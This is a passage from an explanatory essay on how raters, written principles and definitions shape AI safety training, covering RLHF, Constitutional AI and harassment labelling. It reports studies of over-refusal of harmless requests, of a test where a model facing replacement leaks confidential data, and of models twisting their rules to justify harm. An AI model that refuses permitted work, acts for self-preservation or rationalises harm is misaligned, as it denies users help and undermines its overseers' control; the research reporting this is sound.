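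*Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025) reports agreement of 0.24 in the smaller part, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Raters' demographic characteristics predicted their ratings only weakly.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to find out why the 123 raters disagreed. For each rater, they had a program learn rules of the form "unsafe if A and B, or C and D", where the letters stand for features such as the chatbot changing the subject. This is the same kind of long "or" that might define art. They had tested the method on five language models acting as raters, and on one set of responses the rules matched 71% to 83% of each model's labels. From the learned rules, they could also correctly tell which of two artificial raters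 had been instructed to treat weapons as safe and which to treat drugs as safe.

The human raters' rules suggested several sources of disagreement. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because the *user* had said something harmful, though the instructions were to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others thought it was unsafe for the chatbot to change the subject instead of objecting, or to ask a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The instructions didn't cover these cases.

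Ratings also differed between groups. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied kindly and asked whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. In another, raters with a college degree objected to a suggestion of tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice, while those with less education didn't. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education caused these differences, and single conversations can't show how large the differences between groups are.

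Other studies found mixed results. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women rated AI-generated images as more harmful, on average, than men did. But in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 people made about 23,000 judgments about which action was preferable in a described situation, and the demographic groups were about equally inclined to choose actions that showed a given trait. This similarity doesn't show that people share a standard, because groups can have the same average while their members disagree strongly.

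Experts disagree too. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health messages on eight five-point scales, some of them close to helpfulness, such as relevance and practical next steps. Agreement was poor, even after a 90-minute session in which they discussed practice ratings. Real differences between the responses accounted for 9% to 30% of the variation in ratings, depending on the scale. These percentages make the disagreement sound larger than it was, because they are also low when the responses are all about equally good. On average, ratings differed from the group's mean by about half a point.

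The lowest figure was for how clearly a response stated the limits of AI. When psychiatrist A gave a 4 on this scale, psychiatrist C almost always gave a 2 (163 times out of 170). In an interview, C said that a response earned a high score only if it explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. This is good evidence that A and C used different standards, though three people are too few to show how common either standard is among psychiatrists.

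### Careless ratings, borderline cases and rival standards

When two raters disagree about a response, one may have been careless, the response may be a borderline case, or they may have rival standards. A single pair of ratings looks the same each way, but further questions would help to tell them apart:

| | The same rater, asked again | Where raters disagree | After they discuss it |
|---|---|---|---|
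| Careless rating | often changes the answer | anywhere, even on clear cases | the careless rater admits a mistake |
| Borderline case | may change the answer | mostly on middling cases | both may remain unsure |
| Rival standards | gives the same answer | where the standards conflict | both understand and still disagree |

Raters who misunderstand the task can seem to have a different standard of helpfulness. Someone who judges the user's message instead of the reply will do so consistently, and a program can learn their rule. Researchers can tell the difference by repeating the instruction and seeing whether the ratings change.

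A difference in strictness can also look like a disagreement about standards. If one person always gives a point less than another, they may have the same idea of a good response but different ideas of what deserves a 4. Asking them which of two responses is better removes this difference, but people with different standards can still rank the two in opposite orders. A and C would probably disagree about whether a response with a referral but no reminder is better than one with a reminder but no referral.

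Raters can rank the same two responses in opposite orders, as with the student's essay. A rater who values doing what is asked might give the finished essay a 5 and the outline a 1, while one who values the student's long-term interests might do the opposite. If a company averages these ratings before training a model on them, both responses get a 3, the same as an answer that both raters found mediocre. The company could instead tell raters which conception of helpfulness to use. Their ratings would then agree much more, but only because the company had already decided what counts as helpful.

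## Harmlessness: training on rated examples and on written principles

To train a model to be harmless, developers often show raters two responses to the same request and ask them to pick the less harmful one, so nobody has to define harm. Alternatively, developers can write down principles and have an AI system apply them.

### Turning choices into rewards

The standard way to train on comparisons is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers start with a model that can already write text, and people choose which they prefer from pairs of its responses. The developers train a second model, the reward model, on these choices to give each response a numerical reward. Then they train the first model to write responses that get higher rewards.

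If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the rewards of two responses, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A)))

This is the logistic function of the reward difference, the same S-shaped curve that Hampton used for membership. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5.

Suppose 100 raters compare A with B, and 70 of them prefer A. The reward model fits these choices best when *P* is 0.7. The gap between the rewards is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

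Suppose the request came from the patient with a one-in-ten chance of surviving five years. Response A states the figure, and response B is vague and comforting. Perhaps all 100 raters found this a close call, and each had a 70% chance of choosing A. Or perhaps 70 firmly believe that patients should get the figure, and 30 firmly believe that stating it is cruel. The gap is 0.85 either way. A model trained only to maximise reward will learn to state the figure every time. That is fine if it was a close call, but if the raters had two standards, the model has learned only the majority's.

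### Killing a Python process

Even when all the raters agree, their choices may fit several rules. Suppose that every request the model learns to refuse contains the word "kill" and expresses violent intent, and that every request it learns to answer does neither. Two rules fit these examples perfectly, and they differ only on requests that the training didn't include:

| Request | In training? | Refuse if it contains "kill" | Refuse if the intent is violent |
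|---|---|---|---|
| How can I kill my neighbour? | yes | refuse | refuse |
| How do I bake bread? | yes | answer | answer |
| How can I kill a Python process? | no | refuse | answer |
| How can I poison my neighbour? | no | answer | refuse |

(Killing a process just means stopping a program.)

For example, a tiny network could have one input for the word and one for the intent. Both weights start at 0, and the delta rule trains the network to output 1 for "refuse" and 0 for "answer". The two inputs always occur together, so every correction changes both weights equally, and they settle at 0.5 each. The Python question and the poison question then both get an output of 0.5, halfway between refusing and answering. Adding the Python question to the training examples with the label "answer" eventually lowers the word's weight to 0 and raises the intent's weight to 1.

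A real model has to work out the intent itself, which may be harder than detecting a word. *Safe Transformer* (2026) describes a research model that refused the Python question because of the word "kill". The model was tested on XSTest, a set of 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones, many of which sound dangerous. It refused 99.5% of the unsafe prompts but answered only 32% of the safe ones.

The misleading cue can also be ordinary wording. To look for such cues, *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) used GPT-4o to delete the openly harmful words from harmful training requests. For example, "Give me step-by-step instructions for building a bomb" might become "Give me step-by-step instructions for building". In the models' internal representations, the harmless requests they wrongly refused were closer to these leftovers than the harmless requests they answered were. This suggests that the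 models had learned to treat innocent wording as a sign of harm.

Better training examples can reduce mistaken refusals. In *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a small model that learned from bare refusals answered just 58% of XSTest's safe prompts. Examples that gave only the reason for refusing reduced these mistakes without making the model less safe. This makes sense because the reason can include the violent intent, which shows that the word itself wasn't the problem. Developers can also add harmless requests that sound harmful, but these eliminate only the wrong rules that someone thought of. *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) supplies a test set of 580 safe and unsafe prompts and marks the words in each that might trigger a refusal.

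Recent commercial models make this mistake much less often. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports how often three of Anthropic's 2025 models refused harmless requests on sensitive topics: 0.23% for Opus 4.5, 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, likewise reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests. (These figures aren't comparable with the XSTest results, because the prompts were different.)

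Many of the mistakes now come from classifiers, separate programs that block requests on certain topics. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5's safeguards sometimes catch harmless requests. They trigger in under 5% of sessions, a figure that includes correct triggers. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes outside tests in which Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of tasks to a less capable model. In the same tests, Vals AI reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to be cautious, so these results don't show that the classifiers learned the wrong category. Anthropic chose the cut-off by weighing one kind of error against the other, as Égré described for classifiers in general.

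### Constitutional AI

In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced people's judgments about harm with a model's judgments based on a list of written principles, the "constitution". In the first stage, a model answered harmful requests, criticised each answer using one of the principles, and rewrote it. The developers then trained the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of responses using a principle, and the developers fitted a reward model to its choices. People still judged which responses were helpful.

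The AI rater gives a probability for each response instead of picking one. Bai and colleagues found that training went better if they limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%. If the AI rater gave a 95% probability that A was less harmful, they recorded 60%. This cut the target gap in reward from ln(0.95/0.05), about 2.94, to ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. So even a near-certain rating from the AI produced a smaller target gap than the 70–30 split among human raters.

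One reason for using written principles was that people could read them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) explains that Bai and colleagues wanted to give models explicit values rather than leave them implicit in people's ratings. Another reason was to make models less evasive. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) notes that human raters had rewarded models for avoiding any touchy subject, whereas models trained with Constitutional AI were more likely to engage with a question and explain why they wouldn't help.

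### One principle or twenty

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model that can apply written principles needs only one. Their specific constitution had four principles for each of five worrying traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. Their general constitution had one principle, roughly "do what's best for humanity", worded in nine ways. An AI rater judged the same pairs of responses under each constitution, and the researchers trained a reward model with 175 billion weights on each set of judgments.

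The two reward models then chose between a risky and a harmless answer to about a thousand questions for each of nine traits. For some traits, the model trained with the general principle did nearly as well as the one trained with specific principles. It did worst on insisting on a self-identity, where it picked the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity.

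They also trained a reward model on the general principle using 97,706 more varied questions. It recognised ordinary harmful responses better than a reward model trained on people's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. This is an impressive result for such a vague instruction, but the test included only pairs where four raters had all agreed, so it left out the disputed cases, where a vague principle is most likely to cause trouble.

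The constitution was also less general than it sounds. Three of its nine versions contrast humanity's good with the AI's own interests or ask about the AI's desires, which strongly hints at power and self-preservation. The varied questions were modelled on questions about the five traits. A fairer test of generality would use harms that nobody considered when writing the principles or the questions.

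When Kundu and colleagues trained an assistant using both the general principle and people's ratings of helpfulness, it was nearly as harmless as one trained with ordinary Constitutional AI. Without the ratings, the assistant became evasive after about 250 training steps. A program that scored conversations for harm rated it as more harmless than the other assistants, but it later fell behind in comparisons by raters, whom the researchers had told to penalise evasiveness. Raters and researchers can therefore have different conceptions of harmlessness, just as they can of helpfulness.

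Kundu and colleagues conclude that general and specific principles are both useful, since specific ones give finer control over particular harms. They also see a "potentially huge problem" in leaving the AI system to decide what the general principle means. Its interpretation will depend on the text it learned from, and may vary with language, culture and era.

### Training a model on its specification

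In Constitutional AI's second stage, the AI rater is given the principles, but the model being trained receives only the rewards. More recent methods teach the model the text itself. In deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, a model learns to reason about its safety specification before it answers. Other methods train a model on documents that discuss its specification, then on examples of good behaviour.

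In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show how such documents can help when examples fit more than one rule. They trained two copies of a model on the same conversations, in which an assistant expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. They had first trained one copy on documents that attributed these preferences to valuing affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to liking American things. The first copy then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second expressed more pro-American opinions. Since the conversations were identical, the documents must have caused the difference.

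In the next, more serious test, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that it may be replaced and can prevent this by, for example, leaking confidential data. The training examples were short conversations that included nothing like this situation. Training on documents plus examples reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. A method based on deliberative alignment reduced it only to 48% and 14%, though with many more examples that method caught up on the second model.

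How a specification is written also matters. Li and colleagues compared five bare rules with the same rules plus either explanations or more detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also reduced cases where a model twisted its own safety rules to justify harm. In one model, these cases fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, also found that including reasons in the training examples helps. When they trained Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in situations much like the test, harmful behaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also explained its ethical reasoning, harmful behaviour fell to about 3%. Training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the assistant gave advice worked even better. Claude produced this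 advice by rewriting its draft answers to fit the relevant part of its constitution, much as in the 2022 method. Without this step, the rate of harmful behaviour was 19%.

These results come from people at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. An outside test, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), was less encouraging. It trained models to choose which ship to send on a trading run. The models first read documents about dispatchers who follow a fair-trading charter. They then learned from 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, one model followed the charter 90% of the time. That figure fell to 13% when 164 of the training examples (2%) instead showed the assistant choosing profit over the charter.

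Baines and colleagues find this surprising, because the model had read a great deal about the charter. But 8,028 of the 8,192 examples fit both maximising profit and following the charter, so they give no reason to prefer either rule. Like the Python question, the other 164 examples (2%) were the only ones that could separate the two rules, and all of them fit only profit maximisation. The result still matters in practice, since a developer could easily include 2% of bad examples by mistake.

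### What each method is good for

Neither method is clearly better for new cases. The email test suggests a model can apply principles to situations unlike its examples, but Baines and colleagues found it may do so unreliably. In another experiment, the final training examples demonstrated only five of the seven rules in their charter. Training on documents about the charter raised the rate at which one model followed the other two rules from 19% to 53%, and raised another model's rate from 26% to 37%. The gain was smaller when the documents described those two rules without showing anyone following them.

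Written principles are easier to correct than rated examples. As Caputo explains, developers can change a principle and have the AI rater redo its comparisons, instead of teaching crowd workers a new policy and having them relabel many responses. A mistake such as refusing any request that contains "kill" is hard to find by reading the ratings, because no single rating shows it. But once someone notices it, a few well-chosen examples may fix it faster than a new sentence in the constitution.

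Outsiders can also read a constitution and argue about it, whereas a comparison records which response won but not why. But they can't check whether the model follows the constitution just by reading it. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated how far models trained with Constitutional AI follow any specific principle. In the ship experiment, the model mostly stopped following the charter after the 164 profit-seeking examples but still endorsed it in conversation about as often as before, so finding the change required testing its choices.

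AI raters are much cheaper than people when a developer needs tens of thousands of comparisons, but a single AI rater will probably repeat the same mistake throughout the data. Human raters are less consistent, but Caputo notes that their different readings of a word may cover more of its meaning. Good explanations can also save money by reducing the amount of data needed. In Kutasov and colleagues' work, 3 million tokens (words or word fragments) of advice did as well as about 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test.

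Developers can train a model on both rated examples and written principles. Anthropic's September system card, for example, describes training aimed at the values in the constitution and mentions crowd workers who select preferred responses.

### Rules, precedents and the meaning of words

Training on written principles also relies on examples. The principle "Choose the less harmful response" doesn't define "harmful", and a model can apply it only because it has already seen the word in a vast number of sentences. Nobody chose most of those sentences to teach the model about harm. Kundu and colleagues also put some sample judgments before the principle when they gave it to their AI rater.

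Lawyers have a similar problem with statutes. Caputo uses the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart's example of a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers cars, but someone has to decide whether it covers bicycles, and a more detailed rule would still leave some cases undecided. Hart thought that all general rules have this "open texture", and that judges have to make a choice in the cases a rule doesn't settle.

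Caputo compares Constitutional AI with Dworkin's theory of law, in which judges should first find the interpretations that fit past decisions and then choose the morally best one. Caputo likens learning from ordinary text to the first step and training on a constitution to the second, but admits that the comparison is loose, because a model learning to predict text doesn't reject precedents for being unjust, whereas Dworkin's judge might.

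The rival approach is closer to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's account of reasoning by analogy. People who disagree about principles can often agree about a case, such as whether a website should treat children differently from adults, and later decisions can build on that agreement. Researchers at the University of Washington have proposed teaching models this way. They ask experts which features of a case matter, such as a user's age, and have a language model write versions of the case that differ in only one of those features. Members of the public then judge how an AI system should respond to each version. This method systematically produces examples like the Python question. When Caputo described it, nobody had used it to train a model.

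Sunstein pointed out that analogies need some principle to show which similarities matter. This is the ugly duckling problem again. In the University of Washington method, experts solve it by choosing the features, but Caputo thinks this gives them too much influence. He proposes that members of the public choose principles, a model generate borderline cases for each principle, and people then decide those cases.

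This seems a sensible way to combine the two methods, since the cases would show what people mean by a principle, which would in turn describe what the cases have in common. But a judge who departs from a precedent is supposed to explain why, while a training example only changes a model's weights a little, and a few later examples can undo the change. People who choose the same principle may also decide its borderline cases differently, so a developer would still have to choose which decisions to use.

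## Harassment: how much a detailed written definition settles

A company that screens chatbot conversations has to decide repeatedly whether something is harassment. Most published definitions of harassment are only a sentence or two long. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) collects several. OpenAI's definition covers content that "expresses, incites, or promotes harassing language towards any target", which doesn't help anyone who is unsure what harassing language is. Another, from a set of categories called AEGIS, includes content that people may use to "torment or annoy" someone in real life, which could cover many ordinary arguments.

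Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, wanted a definition so detailed that any two labellers reading it would give the same answer. Their document on harassment is more than 300 lines long.

### Ten parts and three conditions

They call the document a constitution, but unlike the principles in Constitutional AI, it defines a single category. All their constitutions have the same ten parts:

| Part | What it contains for harassment |
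|---|---|
| Metadata | Version number, parent category and similar details |
| Definition | A short summary |
| Key terms | Three conditions, with inclusions and exclusions for each |
| Scope | An instruction to judge the whole conversation, not single messages |
| Behaviours | Types such as threats, bullying, stalking and publishing private details |
| Conservatism | An instruction to flag only when every condition clearly holds |
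| Intent and content | Separate labels for what the user is trying to do and what appears in the conversation |
| Boundaries | Rulings on where neighbouring categories begin |
| Examples | Worked cases with reasons |
| Edge cases | Rulings on ambiguous cases, including past disagreements |

Under this definition, a conversation counts as harassment only if it involves a real target, hostile personal intent, and targeting behaviour that is sustained, coordinated or threatening. On the classical view, every concept has a definition of this form. But the last condition lists alternatives, so a single threat and a month of insults can both count as harassment without having much in common.

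The separate labels for intent and content remove one cause of disagreement. Some of the safety raters described earlier judged the user's message when they were supposed to judge only the reply. If a user asks for a defamatory message about a coworker and the chatbot refuses, a rater with two labels can record that the conversation has harassing intent but no harassing content.

The document grows when someone notices a wrong label or when two models label the same example differently. An AI system traces the problem to a section and drafts a change, which a person accepts, edits or rejects.

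### Fewer disagreements

To test the method, Berlin and Swanda had six models label 1,200 real ChatGPT conversations for each of three categories, including 200 that an automatic filter had marked as suspicious. The models labelled every conversation twice, once using Cisco's one-paragraph definition and once using the long document. The table shows how often four of the models disagreed with a fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, about harassment, per 1,000 conversations:

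| Model | Intent, paragraph | Intent, long document | Content, paragraph | Content, long document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.5 | 0.7 | 5.1 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 24.1 | 1.0 | 47.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 22.9 | 0.4 | 42.2 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 40.4 | 5.9 | 66.2 | 6.8 |

The largest improvement was from 22.9 to 0.4, a factor of 57. Berlin and Swanda attribute it to the document's explicit exclusions, such as fiction without a real target and insults aimed at the chatbot. GPT-5.4 Nano, the smallest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.4 models, often did not apply these exclusions and treated fictional characters as real people.

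These rates make the remaining disagreement look smaller than it is. Berlin and Swanda weight the results to match ordinary traffic, using a rate of 0.88% for harassment, so all 200 suspicious conversations together count for only about 9 in every 1,000. With that weighting, GPT-5.4's rate of 1.0 for intent could come from disagreement about roughly 23 of the suspicious conversations or just one of the others. The narrow margin of error (±0.4) suggests that it came from the suspicious ones, in which case the two models still disagreed about more than a tenth of them. The long document probably helped mainly by stopping the models from disagreeing about ordinary conversations.

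Berlin and Swanda also gave the document to human annotators, who labelled 392 requests from HarmBench, a set of harmful prompts. On harassing intent, three people disagreed about 17 requests and three models about 15. For non-violent crime, the people disagreed about 301 requests per 1,000 and the models about 84. Much of that gap may come from about 100 requests like one for help downloading a copyrighted film for free. The document lists piracy as a crime, but three of the four annotators didn't flag that request.

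### Agreement and correctness

If labellers agree, they are probably reading the written definition the same way, but the definition could still be wrong. For example, labellers would agree perfectly if the definition excluded everything from harassment.

Berlin and Swanda's first version had a milder form of this problem. It excluded political criticism of public figures. On HarmBench, labels based on it missed 26 cases of harassment, 17 of which were requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. All four annotators had labeled 23 of the 26 as harassment. After several revisions, the labels still missed 48% of what people called harassment, down from 65%. The F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect match, rose from 0.47 to 0.65.

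Berlin and Swanda concluded that annotators were wrong not to flag piracy, but changed the document when annotators flagged invented stories about politicians. Both decisions seem sensible, but reaching them took a view about what the categories were for, which a more careful reading of the document couldn't have supplied. If harassment is essentially contested, as helpfulness may be, some people will reject that view even when they fully understand it.

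Consistency is still valuable, because two users who send the same message should get the same treatment, and a mistake is easier to find if everyone makes it in the same way. Outsiders can't check Cisco's rulings for mistakes, though, because Berlin and Swanda haven't released the documents, which contain examples of abuse that people could misuse.

### Vehicles in the park

Even with the long documents, the three strongest models produced 191 disagreements across the three categories. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample and found that most were real ambiguities, with the models citing different provisions of the same document. Many involved role-play aimed at real people. In others, a rule about slurs conflicted with an exception for education. The conservatism instruction didn't settle these cases, because two models given "HIGH" could still treat the user with different degrees of suspicion.

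Waismann's idea of open texture helps explain why a definition can't settle everything in advance. Open texture is the possibility that some new case will make us hesitate over whether a concept applies. *Rethinking Hart* (Zeifert, 2020) quotes his examples. We might define gold by the light it gives off, but a substance could pass every chemical test for gold and emit a new sort of radiation. Or the cat next door could grow to a gigantic size. Waismann distinguished this from vagueness, where people already hesitate, as they do over whether bookends are furniture. The concept of a cat has open texture even though nobody hesitates over ordinary cats.

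*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* traces the idea to Wittgenstein and objects that Waismann doesn't properly separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. The giant animal might be a cat even though we can't tell, or the meaning of "cat" might not settle whether it is one. More research could help only if we lack knowledge; otherwise we have to decide how to use the word.

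Hart's rule against vehicles in the park is a more ordinary example. *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) calls clear cases such as cars the "core of settled meaning" and debatable ones such as roller skates the "penumbra". Some scholars think Hart and Waismann were describing different things, since roller skates are easy to foresee and giant cats aren't. Zeifert argues that the difference is one of degree. The cases that harassment documents have to cover also seem to range from easy to hard to foresee. Their writers can easily foresee role-play, but may not expect a chatbot to start abusing its own user, which was another source of disagreement in Cisco's data.

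*A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) discusses a harder case that the legal philosopher Lon Fuller put to Hart. Some patriots want to put a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it's far from clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that you can never apply a rule without understanding its purpose. This may be too strong, since a park keeper can turn away a delivery van without considering why the rule exists. But the truck shows that doubts can arise even about the clearest members of a category. Cisco's harassment document needed a similar exception. A threat is about as clear a case of harassing content as there is, but a later version of the document excludes threats that someone quotes to report them.

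Adding rules helps because most new cases resemble old ones. Once the park has a rule that allows bicycles, nobody needs to argue about ordinary bicycles again. But the new rule contains the word "bicycle", so someone may have to decide whether it covers electric bicycles that are as fast as mopeds. Rules can also conflict. Ten rules make 45 pairs that might conflict, and a hundred make 4,950.

In a passage that Zeifert quotes, Hart says that a rule could provide for every possibility in advance only if the world had a finite number of features and we knew all the ways they could combine. Gaut's ten criteria for art meet that condition, with exactly 1,024 combinations. Conversations have no complete list of features, so a document can settle only the combinations its writers thought of.

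### Different readings of one rule

Legal systems have ways of limiting how much judges can disagree. He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested two of them on language models. They adapted 56 rules from an earlier constitution for Claude and asked five models whether the responses in real conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the rule that a response must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them.

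They measured disagreement by entropy. If a proportion *p* of the readings find that a response complies and the rest find that it doesn't, the entropy is

*H* = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

This measure is 0 if all the readings agree and 1 if they split evenly. With twelve readings, a split of 11 to 1 gives 0.41 and a split of 8 to 4 gives 0.92.

The twelve readings came from legal approaches to interpretation. A narrow reading keeps to the words of the rule, as textualist judges do, and a broad reading follows its purpose. The other ten use more specific principles that courts apply to statutes. One remedy was to tell all five models to use the same reading of a rule. On the five most disputed rules, disagreement was at or near its highest without this instruction. Many of the readings reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few did so on the rule about humanity's benefit.

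The other remedy was to rewrite the rule, as a legislature might, and keep the version that produced the least disagreement. One rule originally required a response to minimise overall threats to humanity. Average entropy fell from 0.413 to 0.033 when the revised rule required it to "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Another rule said a response must "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. Changing this to "must not promote or condone" reduced entropy from 0.265 to 0.027.

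That last change makes agreement easier because the new rule requires less. A strict reader might say that a bread recipe breaks the original rule because it doesn't oppose torture, but it clearly doesn't condone torture either. The change would matter more for a neutral history of torture, which passes under the new wording even if the rule's author wanted such texts to condemn torture. Most of the seven people who compared the chosen revisions with the originals saw no substantial change in meaning. However, He and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't guarantee that a rule still does what its author intended.

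### Principles that conflict

Principles in a specification can also conflict, even when each is clear enough on its own. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and had language models write a request for each pair that forced a trade-off between the two values. They then added versions in which the user clearly favoured one value. In one request, a user with a board meeting in 30 minutes wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

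Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests. Another model scored each answer from 0, for strongly opposing a value, to 6, for strongly favouring it. Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores, taking the larger of the results for the two values. For example, if six answers score 1 and six score 5, the disagreement is 2. They counted 1.5 or more as high. Out of about 300,000 distinct scenarios, more than 70,000 showed substantial disagreement among most of the models.

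Models from different companies have different specifications, so disagreement between them doesn't necessarily mean that any specification is faulty. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models and had three models judge whether their answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. All five failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of scenarios where they disagreed strongly. When five quite different answers all break the specification, it may be that no answer can satisfy it, or the five answers may just be bad. The examples therefore matter more than the percentages.

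Some examples look like contradictions. The specification required models to assume that users have good intentions, and also to avoid giving help that could be dangerous. If a request has a legitimate research use but carries some risk, refusing breaks one principle and answering breaks the other. Other examples seem ambiguous rather than contradictory. One model's answer to a question about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions emphasized fairness, and another's emphasized the market. Both failed the requirement to take an objective point of view, but it's hard to say what an objective answer would have been.

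The three judges often disagreed too. Their kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. In one case, the assistant gave a parent the home-school science curriculum they wanted, without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 rated the response compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it inaccurate because it left out two well-established theories. OpenAI could settle this with a ruling on omissions, and it has since revised the specification. Because the scenarios were designed to be difficult, the results don't show how often such conflicts arise in ordinary use.

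### What annotators decide for themselves

When principles conflict or give no answer, the person or model labelling the responses has to decide. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025) call this freedom "discretion" in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, and tried to measure it in two sets of human ratings. They had GPT-4o judge which of two responses better followed each of 21 principles, such as rejecting cruelty and being helpful. The principles conflicted for 15% to 20% of the pairs. For the rest, either no principle favoured one response over the other, or all those that did favoured the same one.

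When the principles favoured one response, human annotators chose the other in 28.9% of cases in Anthropic's data, and in 14% to 20% of cases in a dataset from Peking University, depending on what they were rating. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems unfair, because the annotators weren't working from those 21 principles. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. Berlin and Swanda's study is better evidence about detailed specifications, because their annotators had the specification and many still ignored what it said about piracy.

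Buyl and colleagues also point out that adding principles has a drawback. With more principles, there will be fewer pairs where no principle favors either option, but probably more pairs where the principles conflict. A longer specification may therefore change the decisions annotators have to make without necessarily reducing their number by much.

### A joke about a driving test

Suppose a user writes to a chatbot: "Sam has failed his driving test three times. We've posted a joke about it in the group chat every day this week. Write today's." The chatbot replies, "Sam doesn't park so much as come to rest." Is this harassment?

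The short definitions give different answers. Under the AEGIS definition, the daily joke is probably harassment, since it could well annoy Sam. Under OpenAI's, the answer depends on whether the joke is harassing language, which is what we wanted to know. Cisco's paragraph is at least relevant, since it mentions bullying and emotional abuse, but it doesn't help to distinguish a bully from a friend.

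Going by the published outline of Cisco's long document, the joke is not harassment. Sam is a real target, and a week of jokes is arguably sustained, but nothing in the request shows hostile personal intent. Since every condition must clearly hold, the labeller flags neither intent nor content. This is probably the right answer for most groups of friends. The document also makes clear what would change the answer, for example if the user added that they wanted to drive Sam out of the group. But bullies could send the same request, and they often say they were only joking. The intent condition also covers only the people making the jokes. If Sam had asked them to stop and they thought he was being oversensitive, they might feel no hostility, but many people would still call the jokes harassment.

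A labeller could instead compare the request with earlier cases. Four of the cases below come from Berlin and Swanda's paper, and the birthday speech is invented.

| Case | Real target | Slurs or threats | Repeated | Harassment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous note with slurs about a classmate | yes | yes | no | yes |
| "Rude bot" abuses a real person's photo | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Bomb threat with no identifiable target | no | yes | no | no |
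| Slur aimed at the chatbot | no | yes | no | no |
| Teasing speech for a friend's birthday | yes | no | no | no |
| Daily joke about Sam | yes | no | yes | ? |

Medin and Schaffer's exemplar model can turn these comparisons into a probability. If each difference multiplies similarity by 0.3, the joke has a similarity of 0.09 to each case of harassment and 0.027 to the bomb threat and the slur. With only Berlin and Swanda's four cases, the probability of harassment is 0.18/0.234, or 77%. The birthday speech differs from the joke in one feature, so its similarity is 0.3, and including it cuts the probability to 34%.

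A labeller can recognise friendly teasing by comparing cases, without a rule about it, but only if someone has already labelled a similar case. The result also depends on which features the labeller compares. The table has no column for whether Sam finds the jokes funny, because the conversation doesn't show it. The chatbot could have asked Sam, but a labeller reading the conversation afterwards can't find out.
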